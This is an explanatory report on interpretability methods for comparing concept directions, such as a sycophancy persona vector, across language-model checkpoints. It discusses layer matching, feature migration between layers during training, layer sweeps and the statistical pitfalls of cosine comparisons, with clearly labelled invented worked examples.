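# Matching layers before comparing concept directions across model checkpoints

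## What has to be matched when two checkpoints are compared

A concept direction is a vector inside a neural network that stands for a concept, such as sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). To follow a concept through training, researchers extract its vector from an earlier and a later checkpoint (saved copies of a language model) and measure the angle between the two vectors. The larger the angle, the more training appears to have changed how the model represents the concept.

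A language model has dozens of layers, and each layer has its own version of a concept direction. Anyone comparing two checkpoints has to decide which layer in one to match with which layer in the other. Most researchers use the same layer number in both.

### Layers, the residual stream and checkpoints

Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a second part that processes each token separately. This report numbers layers from the input upward, so lower layers are nearer the text.

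The running vector for each token is the residual stream. A layer does not replace it but adds something to it. After layer $\ell$ the stream is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + o_1 + o_2 + \dots + o_\ell,$$

where $h_0$ is the token's starting vector and $o_k$ is the output of layer $k$. The numbers in $h_\ell$ are the activations at layer $\ell$. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, drew two consequences from this that matter here. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer removes it. And the stream has no preferred set of axes: one could rotate the whole of it, rotate every weight matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with the same behaviour.

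A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one point in training. It may come from pretraining, when the model learns to predict text, or from the fine-tuning that follows. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, for example, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) used 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open language model.

### Directions, probes, steering and cosine

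The simplest way to get a direction is a difference of means. Run texts that express the concept through the model, and texts that do not, then average the activations at one layer within each set and subtract:

$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{+} - \bar{h}_\ell^{-}.$$

For a behavioural trait, the texts are usually the model's own answers, and the result is called a trait direction, or persona vector. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) automates the procedure, starting from a plain-language description of the trait. Moskvoretskii and colleagues adapted it to models that had not been trained as assistants. They use some prompts to bring out the trait and others to suppress it, and a second language model scores every continuation from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. Only continuations that pass the threshold for each score are included in the averages.

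The other common method is to train a probe, a simple classifier (usually linear) that detects the concept from the activations. A linear probe has one weight per dimension, so its weights also form a vector.

Steering means adding a direction $v_\ell$ to the activations $h_\ell$ while the model runs, $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + \alpha v_\ell$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. If answers become more sycophantic when a researcher adds the sycophancy direction, that direction has a causal effect on the behaviour. Anthropic used steering to check for this kind of effect.

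To compare two directions, researchers nearly always use cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which ignores length. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. In a space of 4,096 dimensions two random vectors typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in either direction, so 0.5 is far above chance, and yet it is an angle of 60 degrees.

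The recipe used to compute a concept vector also affects the cosine similarity. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) compared vectors from other recipes with the difference-of-means vector, with no training step in between. The cosine was 0.86 for a logistic-regression probe, 0.70 for ridge regression, and 0.29 for the first principal component. So at least the recipe has to stay the same across checkpoints.

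### Why the same layer number is the default

The two checkpoints share an architecture, so layer 16 exists in both and its vectors have the same number of dimensions. They also share an ancestry, which I think matters more because the architecture leaves the stream free to rotate. Two models trained from different random starts could represent the same concept in unrelated coordinates, which would make the cosine between their directions meaningless. A later checkpoint starts in the earlier one's coordinates. The architecture doesn't keep it there, but the vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues took from early pretraining still steer the finished model, which would be hard to explain if the coordinates had changed completely.

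The residual stream carries information forward, but a concept direction can still turn between adjacent layers, so a small error in depth may also matter. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) reports similarities between adjacent layers of 0.86 to 0.99 in eight language models of the Pythia and OLMo-2 families. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score for how similarly two sets of activations arrange the same inputs. Standard linear CKA does not change when one set of activations rotates, so a concept direction can turn from one layer to the next even when the score is high. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) uses plain cosine between activation vectors, which does register rotation, and also finds neighbouring layers relatively similar, more so in larger models. But a concept direction is a small part of the whole vector, so it can turn considerably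 while the whole vector hardly changes.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), which studies language models of 28 to 34 layers, argues that two steering directions in the same model rotate together with depth, so comparing them at the same layer cancels out the rotation. Between two checkpoints, this works only if the concept's direction rotates at the same depth in both, which is the assumption in dispute.

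When models have different numbers of layers, relative depth replaces the layer number. It can be defined, for example, as $\ell/(L-1)$ for layer $\ell$ of $L$, counting from zero. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) cautions that layers at the same relative depth do not necessarily perform the same computation.

### Four ways to get a low cosine

Suppose the cosine at layer 16 comes out low. Because the residual stream is a sum, the difference of means is a sum as well:

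$$v_\ell = \delta_0 + \delta_1 + \dots + \delta_\ell,$$

where $\delta_k$ is the difference of means in the output of layer $k$ alone, and $\delta_0$ the difference already present in the starting vectors. The direction at layer 16 is a running total of what every layer so far has contributed to the contrast. Several quite different changes can alter that total.

The concept may have moved to a different depth between checkpoints. For example, contributions that came from layers 12 to 16 in the earlier checkpoint may come from layers 10 to 14 in the later one, with other contributions added to them by layer 16. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026), which studies image classifiers, uses the term "feature migration" for a change in the layer where a feature is most detectable.

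A shift in layer can distort the comparison because a concept's direction usually changes from one layer to another. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) followed 17 concepts through 29 pretrained language models. For each concept, it took the range of layers around a peak in the separation between the two classes of text and compared the directions at the start and end of that range. The mean cosine was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have left it at about 0.97. Both directions come from the same weights, so the difference between them is not due to further training.

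People who build readouts for intermediate layers already know that directions turn from layer to layer. The method in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) needs a separately learned translation for each layer to decode the model's provisional next-token prediction there. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites more direct measurements, including work by Fernando and Guitchounts in which rotation dominates the early layers. How fast a direction turns varies by concept. In the risk-taking study, one persona-based direction kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 with itself across 14 to 16 layers, which the study treats as the exception. For a concept like this, a mismatch of two layers would matter much less.

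The concept may instead have spread over more layers. For example, six layers may now each supply a little of the contrast, when two used to supply nearly all of it. The running total at layer 16 is then incomplete and may point in a different direction from the full sum. Quite possibly no single layer of the later checkpoint matches well, even though the model has lost nothing.

The concept may also have stayed at the same depth while its direction rotated. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) compared the small language model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained by reinforcement learning on maths problems, using 200 reasoning prompts and 200 factual questions. The difference-of-means directions at matching layers had an average cosine of 0.45 and a minimum of 0.17. Yet a newly trained classifier still separated the two groups with 99.5% accuracy at its best layer, compared with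 99.75% in the original model. Within the original model, the difference-of-means and probe directions had a cosine of about 0.85, so the change between checkpoints was larger than the difference between methods. Activations for identical prompts also shifted, with a cosine between checkpoints of 0.99 at layer 1 and 0.49 at layer 28, which suggests that the whole coordinate frame changed rather than just one concept's direction.

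I think this is good evidence that a concept can stay readable while its direction changes, but weaker evidence for pure rotation. The contrast was almost perfectly readable at every layer of the original model, so readability could not have revealed a move to another layer. A classifier that used only word frequencies also reached 96% on these prompts, so the direction may partly represent vocabulary.

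Finally, the estimate may be noisy. Let $S$ be the distance between the two class means divided by the typical spread within a class (the separation score that Henry uses), and $n$ the number of texts per class. Adding up the sampling errors of the means gives, for two independent estimates of one unchanged direction, a cosine of roughly

$$\frac{1}{1 + 2/(nS^2)}.$$

With $S = 0.5$ and 100 texts per class, that is 0.93. With 20 texts it is 0.71, even though the concept is the same. Using the same texts in both checkpoints helps because both then share part of the error. Trait directions are vulnerable to this error because the model itself generates the texts. In the experiments of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, the share of continuations that express the trait generally rises during pretraining, so their earliest vectors probably use the fewest texts. A useful check, from *Understanding Unreliability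 of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is the average cosine between each pair's difference and the final vector. A low value means that the final vector is an average of differences that point in many directions.

The choice of prompts can distort a comparison more than sampling error does. Moskvoretskii and colleagues elicited "evil" from a single OLMo-3-7B checkpoint through character descriptions, dialogues and stories. The three vectors had pairwise cosines below 0.5, though all of them worked for steering. When they replaced the model that scored the texts, the cosines stayed at 0.93 or above. A researcher who used descriptions for one checkpoint and dialogues for the next could mistake the change of format for an effect of training.

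These causes can occur together. A low score can also mean that the concept has disappeared from the later checkpoint. Järve and colleagues list this possibility for their own feature-matching scores, along with shifting, rotating and splitting. Training a new probe on the later checkpoint will usually show whether the concept is still there.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has two checkpoints of a 32-layer model, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The researcher extracts a sycophancy direction at layer 16 of the earlier checkpoint and compares it with the sycophancy directions at two layers of the later one.

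| Layer in the later checkpoint | Cosine with layer 16 of the earlier one | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.55 | 57° |
| 14 | 0.85 | 32° |

The weights are the same in both rows, so the apparent size of the change depends on the layer chosen. The squared cosine, which is the share of one unit vector's squared length that lies along the other, is 30% in the first row and 72% in the second. A reader who saw only the first row would naturally conclude that fine-tuning overhauled the model's representation of sycophancy. With both rows, it looks as if most of the direction survived and now appears two layers lower.

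The higher-scoring layer pair is not necessarily the right match. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out that taking the best score over many layer pairs inflates it by chance, and two 32-layer checkpoints have 1,024 pairs. Chance alone would not produce 0.85 here, since the best of 1,024 independent random pairs in 4,096 dimensions would reach about 0.05. But if layers 13, 14 and 15 all score around 0.8, noise determines which one scores highest, and the data don't support a claim as precise as "two layers lower".

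Comparing layers within the earlier checkpoint can test whether the concept simply moved down by two layers. If it did, layer 16 of the later checkpoint should resemble layer 18 of the earlier one, so the cosine between layers 16 and 18 of the earlier checkpoint should also be near 0.55. If that cosine is 0.95, the concept's direction barely changes between those layers, and a simple shift cannot explain the drop.

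### Three meanings of where a concept lives

Saying that a concept has moved assumes that it has a location, which researchers define in at least three ways. It can be the layers that compute the concept, meaning those whose outputs $\delta_k$ build up the contrast. It can also be the layers where a probe or a difference of means can read the concept, or those where changing the concept changes the model's behaviour, which steering tests.

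Even within one checkpoint, the layer where a model computes or uses a concept can differ from the layers where the concept can be read. Information stays in the residual stream, so a concept computed at layer 8 may be readable at layer 25, long after the model has used it. Henry objects that the usual ways of choosing a layer confuse where a model stores a concept with where a probe best recovers it. In the Qwen3 experiment, the difference of means did best at layer 18 and the probe direction at layer 12, but both were close to perfect from the start of the stack, so knowing where the concept could be read barely narrowed down the layer.

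Researchers mostly choose steering layers by convention. Fonseca Rivera and Africa added their vectors about two-thirds of the way up in seven models with 28 to 80 layers, based on earlier work. Moskvoretskii and colleagues chose layer 16 or 20 because middle-to-late layers had steered personas best in previous studies, and they kept that layer fixed as they followed each vector through pretraining. This is a sensible way to choose a layer for steering, but it doesn't show that the same layer performs the same stage of the computation in every checkpoint. Fine-tuning could in principle shift the layers that compute sycophancy without shifting the layer where steering works best.

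## Evidence that features change layer during training

The layer where a feature is easiest to detect does change, mostly early in training. The most detailed evidence comes from small image classifiers. Studies of language models cover pretraining and follow broad linguistic skills or the effects of whole layers, not single concepts such as sycophancy. There is much less evidence on fine-tuning.

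### Single features in an image classifier

Järve and colleagues trained ViT-Tiny, a vision transformer with 12 layers and 192-dimensional activations. A vision transformer processes an image as a grid of patches, roughly as a language model processes tokens. One run used ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and another used Mixed 10, a smaller set with ten broad classes. Each run lasted 300 epochs, or passes through the data. The researchers looked only at the CLS token, an extra token that collects information from the patches and that the model uses to predict the class.

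They trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) at each epoch and layer. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation vector as a few active features drawn from a large learned set. Each SAE had 960 features, with about 32 active per image. Unlike probing, which can only follow concepts that someone has already labelled, an SAE works without anyone naming its features in advance, and many of them have no obvious meaning.

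Following a feature requires a way to recognise it at another layer or epoch. Each feature has an activation profile, the list of its activations over the test images (50,000 for ImageNet-1k). Two profiles match if they rank the images in a similar order, as measured by Spearman's rank correlation $\rho$. For a feature $k$ found at a reference point $A$ (one layer at one epoch), Järve and colleagues compute two scores at every other point $B$.

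The fixed-SAE score applies the autoencoder from $A$ to the activations at $B$ and correlates the new profile of feature $k$ with the old one. It is high if the same direction still picks out the same images. The independent-SAE score uses the autoencoder trained at $B$ and takes whichever of its features has the best-matching profile. It can recover a feature whose direction has changed, provided that the second autoencoder learned it. The final score is the larger of the two:

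$$r_k^{A \to B} = \max\left(\rho\big(z_k^{A},\, z_k^{B \leftarrow A}\big),\ \max_j \rho\big(z_k^{A},\, z_j^{B}\big)\right).$$

Here $z_k^{A}$ is the original profile, $z_k^{B \leftarrow A}$ the profile from the transferred autoencoder, and $z_j^{B}$ the profile of feature $j$ in the autoencoder trained at $B$.

A rotation lowers the cosine between two concept directions, just as it lowers the fixed-SAE score. The independent score avoids this problem, but with hundreds of candidates at $B$, a different feature that responds to similar images can be mistaken for the original. Järve and colleagues checked only one of thousands of features by eye. The result was reassuring for that feature, since its best matches in later epochs also responded to tube-like objects.

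The scores give each feature a layer profile at every epoch. After discarding scores below half of the feature's best match, the researchers compute a layer centre, the average number of the surviving layers, weighted by score. The signed drift is then

$$D = m_{\text{end}} - m_{\text{start}},$$

where $m_{\text{start}}$ and $m_{\text{end}}$ are the layer centres over the first and last 5% of the epochs in which the feature is active. A feature counts as migrating if its centre moves by more than one layer, with negative values for movement toward earlier layers. Features that are too spread out go into a separate class. The cutoff works out at an average width of about three and a half layers in this 12-layer model.

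### What moved, and when

Features rarely moved toward deeper layers. No more than 4% did so at any reference point, and the few peaks came mostly from early checkpoints. Features moved toward earlier layers more often, also mainly in the first part of training. At its strongest, this drift averaged about 2.5 layers, or a fifth of the network's depth. For example, features that the autoencoders found at the first epoch tended to start around layers 3 to 5 and finish around layers 1 to 3.

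Deeper layers stabilised first. Earlier layers also stabilised as training went on, but never to the same extent. In this model, matching by layer number would therefore be safest when comparing a deep layer across two late checkpoints, and riskiest when one checkpoint comes from early in training.

Features migrated toward earlier layers with the same timing on both datasets, but the migration affected mostly the early layers on ImageNet-1k and the later layers on Mixed 10. The kind of feature did not help to predict movement, since features specific to one class of object migrated in much the same way as the others. Knowing how one concept moved therefore gives a researcher little basis for guessing how another will move, even in the same network.

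A feature can count as migrating without leaving its old layer. If a feature is detectable only at layer 10 in the first half of training and equally detectable at layers 7 to 10 in the second half, its centre falls from 10 to 8.5. On average it is still narrow enough to stay out of the "spread" class, so it counts as migrating toward earlier layers, even though it is still as detectable at layer 10 as at any other layer. This pattern is quite likely because the residual stream carries earlier results forward. Järve and colleagues found some broadening, with features taken from the first layer covering more layers when the reference point came later in training.

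If a feature has left layer 10, its direction there may be gone. If the feature has only become available at earlier layers as well, the direction may survive at layer 10, possibly altered by what those earlier layers contribute. Layer centres alone don't distinguish the two cases, so the whole layer profile is worth checking when comparing concept directions.

The study is also limited to supervised image classification with one small architecture. The researchers leave fine-tuning and repeated runs with other random seeds to future work, and they acknowledge that their categories are partly subjective. Training the autoencoders and computing the scores for ImageNet-1k took about 192 hours on one GPU, and they stopped training each autoencoder after 150 epochs, before full convergence. Two autoencoders trained on the same activations can learn somewhat different features, so without repeated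 runs it is hard to say how much of the smaller movement between layers comes from the autoencoders themselves. A consistent drift of two or more layers in one direction is harder to explain by differences between autoencoders.

Järve and colleagues also cite contrary evidence from Sharon and Dar that deeper layers of image models may change more than shallow ones when training continues for a long time. The runs by Järve and colleagues did not include such long training, so both results may be right.

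### Linguistic skills in BERT

The closest counterpart in language models is an older study, *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023), which followed nine linguistic tasks through the pretraining of BERT, a model that learns by filling in masked words. The tasks ranged from parts of speech to sentiment and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). The researchers used checkpoints from five two-million-step training runs with different random seeds, and trained extra copies to get 29 more checkpoints from the first 20,000 steps.

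The probe takes a weighted mixture of all layers as input and learns the weights along with the classifier. The largest weights show which layers hold the most useful information for a task, and the weighted average of the layer numbers gives the task's layer centre.

All nine centres dipped into the lower half of the model between steps 100 and 1,000. They then climbed together until about step 10,000, 0.5% of the way through training. From then until about step 500,000, the tasks separated, with topic classification moving to lower layers, sentiment and language inference moving to higher ones, and the syntactic tasks settling near the middle.

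In BERT, too, the large collective movement came early in training, but the later movement had no single direction. Sentiment, probably the task closest to a behavioural trait, moved to later layers, against the main trend in the image classifier. The comparison is loose, because the sentiment of a text the model reads is not a disposition in the model's own answers. It is still a reason not to treat "features move toward earlier layers" as a general rule.

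Across the five seeds, the layer centres varied little, although the subspaces that the probes used were almost at right angles, more than 80 degrees apart. In this architecture, a task's depth was therefore reproducible, even though the directions depended on the random start.

Directions also kept rotating within a single run after the probes' accuracy had levelled off. Near the end of training, one task's subspaces at consecutive checkpoints still differed by 5 to 20 degrees. Some of this difference may come from changes in which layers the probe uses, because shifting its weight to other layers gives it a different mixture of activations. The angles alone aren't enough to determine how much of the difference is movement between layers and how much is rotation within a layer.

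Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe their results as correlational and call for checks on larger models that generate text from left to right. They tried several such models, but performance on the tasks had already converged by the earliest public checkpoint. Much of the early movement between layers may therefore be over before most series of published checkpoints begin.

### Interventions in seven language models

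A causal test of depth is to damage each layer in turn and measure how much the output degrades. *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues, 2026) applies this test at eight pretraining checkpoints in seven models. Four of the models generate text left to right (three sizes of Pythia, and OLMo-1B), and three fill in masked words (two sizes of EuroBERT, and ModernCamemBERT).

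They sampled six layers per model and worked on the output of each layer's MLP, the non-attention part. They split each output into components using four standard matrix methods. They then fitted a mask that kept some components and dropped others, rebuilt the output from those that remained, and put this imperfect copy back into the running model. They measured the resulting damage as the shift in the model's predicted distribution over words, using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

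The masks were fitted to preserve different things. Reconstruction masks kept the copy close to the original activations. Fixed-head masks preserved the predictions obtained by passing the layer's activations through a learned linear translation and then the model's own output head. Downstream masks preserved the predictions obtained by passing the copy through all the remaining layers.

These goals led to very different masks. The typical reconstruction mask kept 73% of the available components, and the typical downstream mask kept 6.6%. The downstream copies therefore lost nearly all the variation in the activations, yet the predictions barely changed, partly because the residual stream carries everything the other layers have written past the damaged output.

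For each checkpoint, Bernas and colleagues divided the damage at each sampled layer by the total across all six and computed the centre of these shares. The table shows how much that centre changed from the first checkpoint to the last.

| Model | Layers | Reconstruction masks | Fixed-head masks | Downstream masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 6 | +0.27 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | +0.34 | +0.21 | +0.13 |
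| Pythia-410M | 24 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.12 |
| OLMo-1B | 16 | +0.58 | +0.48 | +0.38 |
| EuroBERT-210M | 12 | +0.38 | +0.35 | +0.22 |
| EuroBERT-610M | 26 | +0.44 | +0.36 | +0.28 |
| ModernCamemBERT | 22 | −0.04 | +0.04 | −0.06 |

The centre moved later in six of the seven models for reconstruction masks (median +0.34) and in all seven for fixed-head masks (median +0.25). For downstream masks it moved later in four models and earlier in three.

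These numbers are shifts on a scale from 0 at the first sampled layer to 1 at the last, not fractions of a layer. The six sampled layers are spaced one fifth apart on this scale, so +0.34 is a shift of about 1.7 places in the list. One place equals one layer only in Pythia-70M, which has just six layers, so its +0.27 means about 1.35 layers. In OLMo-1B, the sampled layers are three apart on average, so +0.58 is roughly nine of its 16 layers. That conversion is approximate because the gaps are uneven.

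A later centre doesn't necessarily mean that anything moved to a later layer, because each layer's share of the damage doesn't show whether the total rose or fell. In the Pythia models, the damage from reconstruction masks tended to grow during training at every sampled layer, and it grew proportionally more at the later ones. In EuroBERT-210M it tended to shrink at every sampled layer, but it shrank more at the earlier ones, so the centre moved later there too. A centre can also move because the activations at some layer became harder to compress, even if the model still uses them for the same things.

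The researchers fitted new components at every checkpoint and did not track them between checkpoints. They ran each model with one seed and measured one prediction per text. Their results show that the distribution of damage over depth changes during pretraining, which is a good reason not to assume a fixed causal profile. They don't show that any particular concept changed layer. The downstream masks bear most directly on behaviour, but they show no common direction.

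### Why the two directions need not conflict

Features moved toward earlier layers in the image classifier, while the intervention effect moved toward later layers in most of the language models. These results don't necessarily conflict, because Järve and colleagues measured where a feature can be detected in the running total of the residual stream, while Bernas and colleagues measured how much the output worsens when a single layer's MLP contribution is imperfect.

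Both changes could happen in one model. Suppose a concept is readable from layer 9 upward at an early checkpoint and from layer 7 upward at a later one, so its centre of detectability has moved down. Over the same period, the last layers may have learned to make finer adjustments to the prediction. An error there would then do more damage than before, which would move the centre of damage up. The last layers may even rely on the concept appearing at a lower layer.

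The image study also covers the very beginning of training, whereas the first checkpoints in the language-model study come between 1,000 and 10,000 updates into pretraining. In BERT, the shared climb was under way or had just ended at about that point. Step counts aren't directly comparable between models with different batch sizes, but some of the early reorganisation had probably happened before the language-model study's first measurement.

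This doesn't establish that the two studies agree. A direct test would need both measurements on the same features in the same checkpoints, and neither study has both.

### Layers that come to depend on one another

*Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) measured how each layer's dependence on the layers below it develops during pretraining in five Pythia models, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. Without this dependence, a layer would add much the same thing to the residual stream whatever the layers below it had written, and its position in the stack would matter little.

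For two layers $i$ and $j$, with $i$ below $j$, their quantity is

$$U_{ij}(h) = g_j\big(h + g_i(h)\big) - g_j(h),$$

where $h$ is the activation vector entering the lower layer and $g_i(h)$ is what layer $i$ adds to it. The first term is layer $j$'s output when layer $i$ has already written to the stream. The second is its output when layer $i$ is skipped. If they are equal, the two layers work independently. For larger groups, the researchers run every possible subset of the layers and subtract whatever the smaller subsets already explain, which leaves the part that needs the whole group.

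They divided the size of this joint part by the size of the last layer's actual output, so that larger outputs alone would not count as more cooperation. They then compared the last checkpoint they measured with the untrained model or the earliest public checkpoint. The ratio rose in all seven models and for every group size from two to six adjacent layers. In Pythia-6.9B, it rose from 0.30 to 0.54 for pairs of layers and from 0.02 to 1.40 for groups of six. The ratio can exceed 1 because it is not a share. In Pythia-1.4B, the increase began only after about 2.1 billion tokens of training.

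The joint part also affects behaviour. Kim and Lim removed it from the stream and, as a control, removed a random direction of the same size at the same place. Removing the joint part harmed next-word prediction more in all 35 combinations of model and group size, though the margin varied widely. For groups of three in Pythia-6.9B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose 809-fold when the joint part was removed and twofold when the random direction was removed. For groups of four in Amber-7B, the increases were 1.10-fold and 1.04-fold.

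Kim and Lim's result matters for layer matching because it undermines the idea that a layer number refers to a fixed stage of processing. What layer 16 does depends on what the layers just below it have written, and that dependence grows with training. If the lower layers begin to supply a concept sooner, layer 16 may do something else with it. This makes it plausible that features change layer, but Kim and Lim did not track where any feature sits, and coordination could strengthen while every feature stayed in place. And since the baseline is an untrained or barely trained model, the large ratios indicate little about how much changes between two late checkpoints.

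### Training after pretraining

The closest evidence on later training comes from teaching new facts to pretrained models. Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, created biographies of fictional people and used them to continue the next-word training of GPT-2, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. None of the models had more than 1.3 billion parameters. At successive checkpoints, they extracted a circuit, a small set of connections between attention heads and other components that retains over 70% of the model's performance on the new facts.

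At first, connections from the lower layers became less common in the circuits, and connections from the middle and deeper layers became more common. The number of mover heads, attention heads that carry information about a sentence's subject to where the model must answer, rose from almost none. Relation heads, which respond to the kind of fact in question, became rarer. Both types of head changed mainly in the middle and deeper layers. The structure largely settled after seven epochs in the smallest GPT-2 and after one in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5.

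Ou and colleagues call this a deep-to-shallow pattern, referring to the order in which the layers learn. In their account, the deeper layers first learn to extract an answer, and the lower layers then build richer representations of the people in question. They infer the second step mainly from performance, which kept improving after the circuit's structure had settled. No single feature moves from a deep layer to a shallow one in this account.

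They also decoded the models' provisional answers at intermediate layers. In GPT-2, the correct answer was at first hard to read in the middle and deeper layers, but it became readable there later in training. Because the facts were new to the model, this result can't show what happens to a concept that was there from the start. It does show that the two kinds of measurement can give different results in the same model, since the circuit's connections shifted toward deeper layers while the answer became readable before the last layer.

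There is direct evidence of changes in depth during pretraining. Readable features in an image classifier and linguistic skills in BERT moved between layers, mostly early in training. Intervention effects also shifted across the sampled layers of most of the seven language models. None of this evidence concerns a trait direction.

These studies offer only indirect evidence about fine-tuning. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fine-tuned BERT from several checkpoints, but they reported task scores, not the layers involved. Ou and colleagues kept the pretraining objective and changed only the text, whereas instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change the objective or the kind of data, often both. Nabi's reinforcement-learning comparison could not have revealed a change of layer either.

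The indirect evidence is mixed. Migration declined during training in the image classifier, and fine-tuning starts from a model that has already been trained at length, so large movements of existing features would be somewhat surprising. The early persona vectors of Moskvoretskii and colleagues also kept working at a fixed layer, although a vector can steer fairly well a few layers away from its best position. However, training on the new biographies reorganised circuits in a pretrained model within a few epochs. Fine-tuning that strengthens an existing behaviour may mostly keep it in the same layers, while fine-tuning that builds a new behaviour could use different ones. Sycophancy could plausibly be either case, depending on how much of it the model had learned from pretraining text.

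## Layer sweeps and the depth at which a concept is easiest to read

The most direct way to find a concept's layer in a checkpoint is a layer sweep, which repeats one measurement at every layer. The scores form a layer profile, and the difference between two checkpoints' profiles gives an estimate of how far the concept has moved.

### Running a sweep

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the usual form of the layer sweep, which trains a separate linear probe on each layer's activations without changing the network. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The deeper layers had no extra information about the image, because they compute everything from the layers before them, but they held it in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily.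 A sweep therefore measures how easily a linear probe can read the information at each layer, not how much information is there.

To compare two checkpoints, a researcher would:

1. run the same labelled texts through both and record the activations at every layer, at the same token position;
2. split the texts into training, validation and test sets, keeping near-duplicates in the same set so that a probe can't score well by recognising a text;
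3. train a new probe at every layer of each checkpoint, with the same recipe throughout;
4. score each probe on the test texts and subtract the accuracy expected by chance.

Each checkpoint needs its own probes because probes trained on an earlier checkpoint become less accurate. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed a version of OLMo-3-7B through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe trained on the base model fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while the accuracy of probes retrained at each checkpoint fell only to 79.2%. Reusing the old probe therefore accounted for about half of the apparent loss.

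Using the same texts is harder for a behavioural trait. If each checkpoint writes its own sycophantic answers, the two profiles differ partly because the answers differ. Running one fixed set of answers through both checkpoints solves this, but the probe then detects sycophancy in the text the checkpoint is given rather than the checkpoint's own tendency to flatter.

### Four ways to compare two profiles

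Let $p(\ell)$ be the accuracy above chance at layer $\ell$, with any negative values set to zero. The peak layer is the layer with the highest score:

$$\hat\ell = \arg\max_\ell\, p(\ell).$$

The layer centre, in the same notation, is

$$c = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, p(\ell)}{\sum_\ell p(\ell)}.$$

The band contains every layer that scores within a margin $m$ of the peak:

$$B_m = \{\ell : p(\ell) \ge p(\hat\ell) - m\}.$$

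The fourth method skips the summaries and slides one curve along the other until they fit best. With $A$ for the earlier checkpoint and $B$ for the later one, the best shift is

$$\hat s = \arg\min_s \frac{1}{n_s}\sum_\ell \big(p_B(\ell+s) - p_A(\ell)\big)^2,$$

where the sum covers the $n_s$ layers at which both curves have a value. A negative shift means that the later curve sits nearer the input. It makes sense to allow only small shifts, since a large one leaves few overlapping layers and they may match by accident.

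The layer centre goes back to Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), who used the same kind of layer-mixing probe in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* as Müller-Eberstein and colleagues. They also computed a second average from how much the score improved each time the probe gained access to one more layer. In the 24-layer version of BERT, many tasks improved most in layers 1 to 7, while the mixture weights were largest in layers 9 to 20. The second average shows where most examples become solvable, while the layer centre, which is based on the mixture weights, shows where the most useful version of the information sits. Switching between them from one checkpoint to the next could make a concept appear to move many layers when it hadn't.

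Other studies use variants of these summaries. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), which follows language models through pretraining, reports the first layer with at least 60% accuracy and the share of layers that reach it. *The Ignition Index* (2026) fits a four-parameter S-shaped curve to accuracy over depth. The curve's midpoint would show where accuracy climbs, which helps when accuracy rises and then levels off without a clear peak.

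### A worked example

Suppose a six-layer model gives these accuracies above chance on a yes-or-no question, where chance is 50%. The numbers are invented.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Later checkpoint | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

The peak moves from layer 4 to layer 3, but the centre moves only about a third of a layer, from $5.70/1.40 = 4.07$ to $6.31/1.69 = 3.73$. With a margin of 0.05, the band grows from layers 4–5 to layers 3–5.

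The new peak is at layer 3, where accuracy is 0.01 higher than at layer 4. With 500 test texts, that is 450 correct against 445. An accuracy of 90% on 500 texts has a standard error of about 0.013, which is larger than the gap. A paired comparison is fairer because both probes were tested on the same texts, but the gap still isn't significant at the 5% level. If 15 texts are classified correctly only at layer 3 and 10 only at layer 4, the difference of five texts has a standard error of five. Even if five texts were classified correctly only at layer 3 and none only at layer 4, an exact two-sided test would give $p = 0.06$.

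Sliding one curve against the other gives an equally uncertain answer. The mean squared difference is 0.0059 with no shift and 0.0053 with a shift of one layer toward the input. Interpolating the later curve between layers gives a best fit at a shift of about half a layer. No single shift fits the whole curve well, because only the left side moved. The earlier curve reaches 0.25 at a depth of about 2.75 and the later one at layer 2, whereas layers 5 and 6 score the same in both.

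The band of layers where the concept is easy to read has therefore widened toward the input rather than shifted from layer 4 to layer 3. The profiles give no good reason to prefer layer 3 of the later checkpoint to layer 4 when comparing directions. A researcher could compute the cosine for all six pairings of a layer from one band with a layer from the other, and check whether the conclusion depends on the pair.

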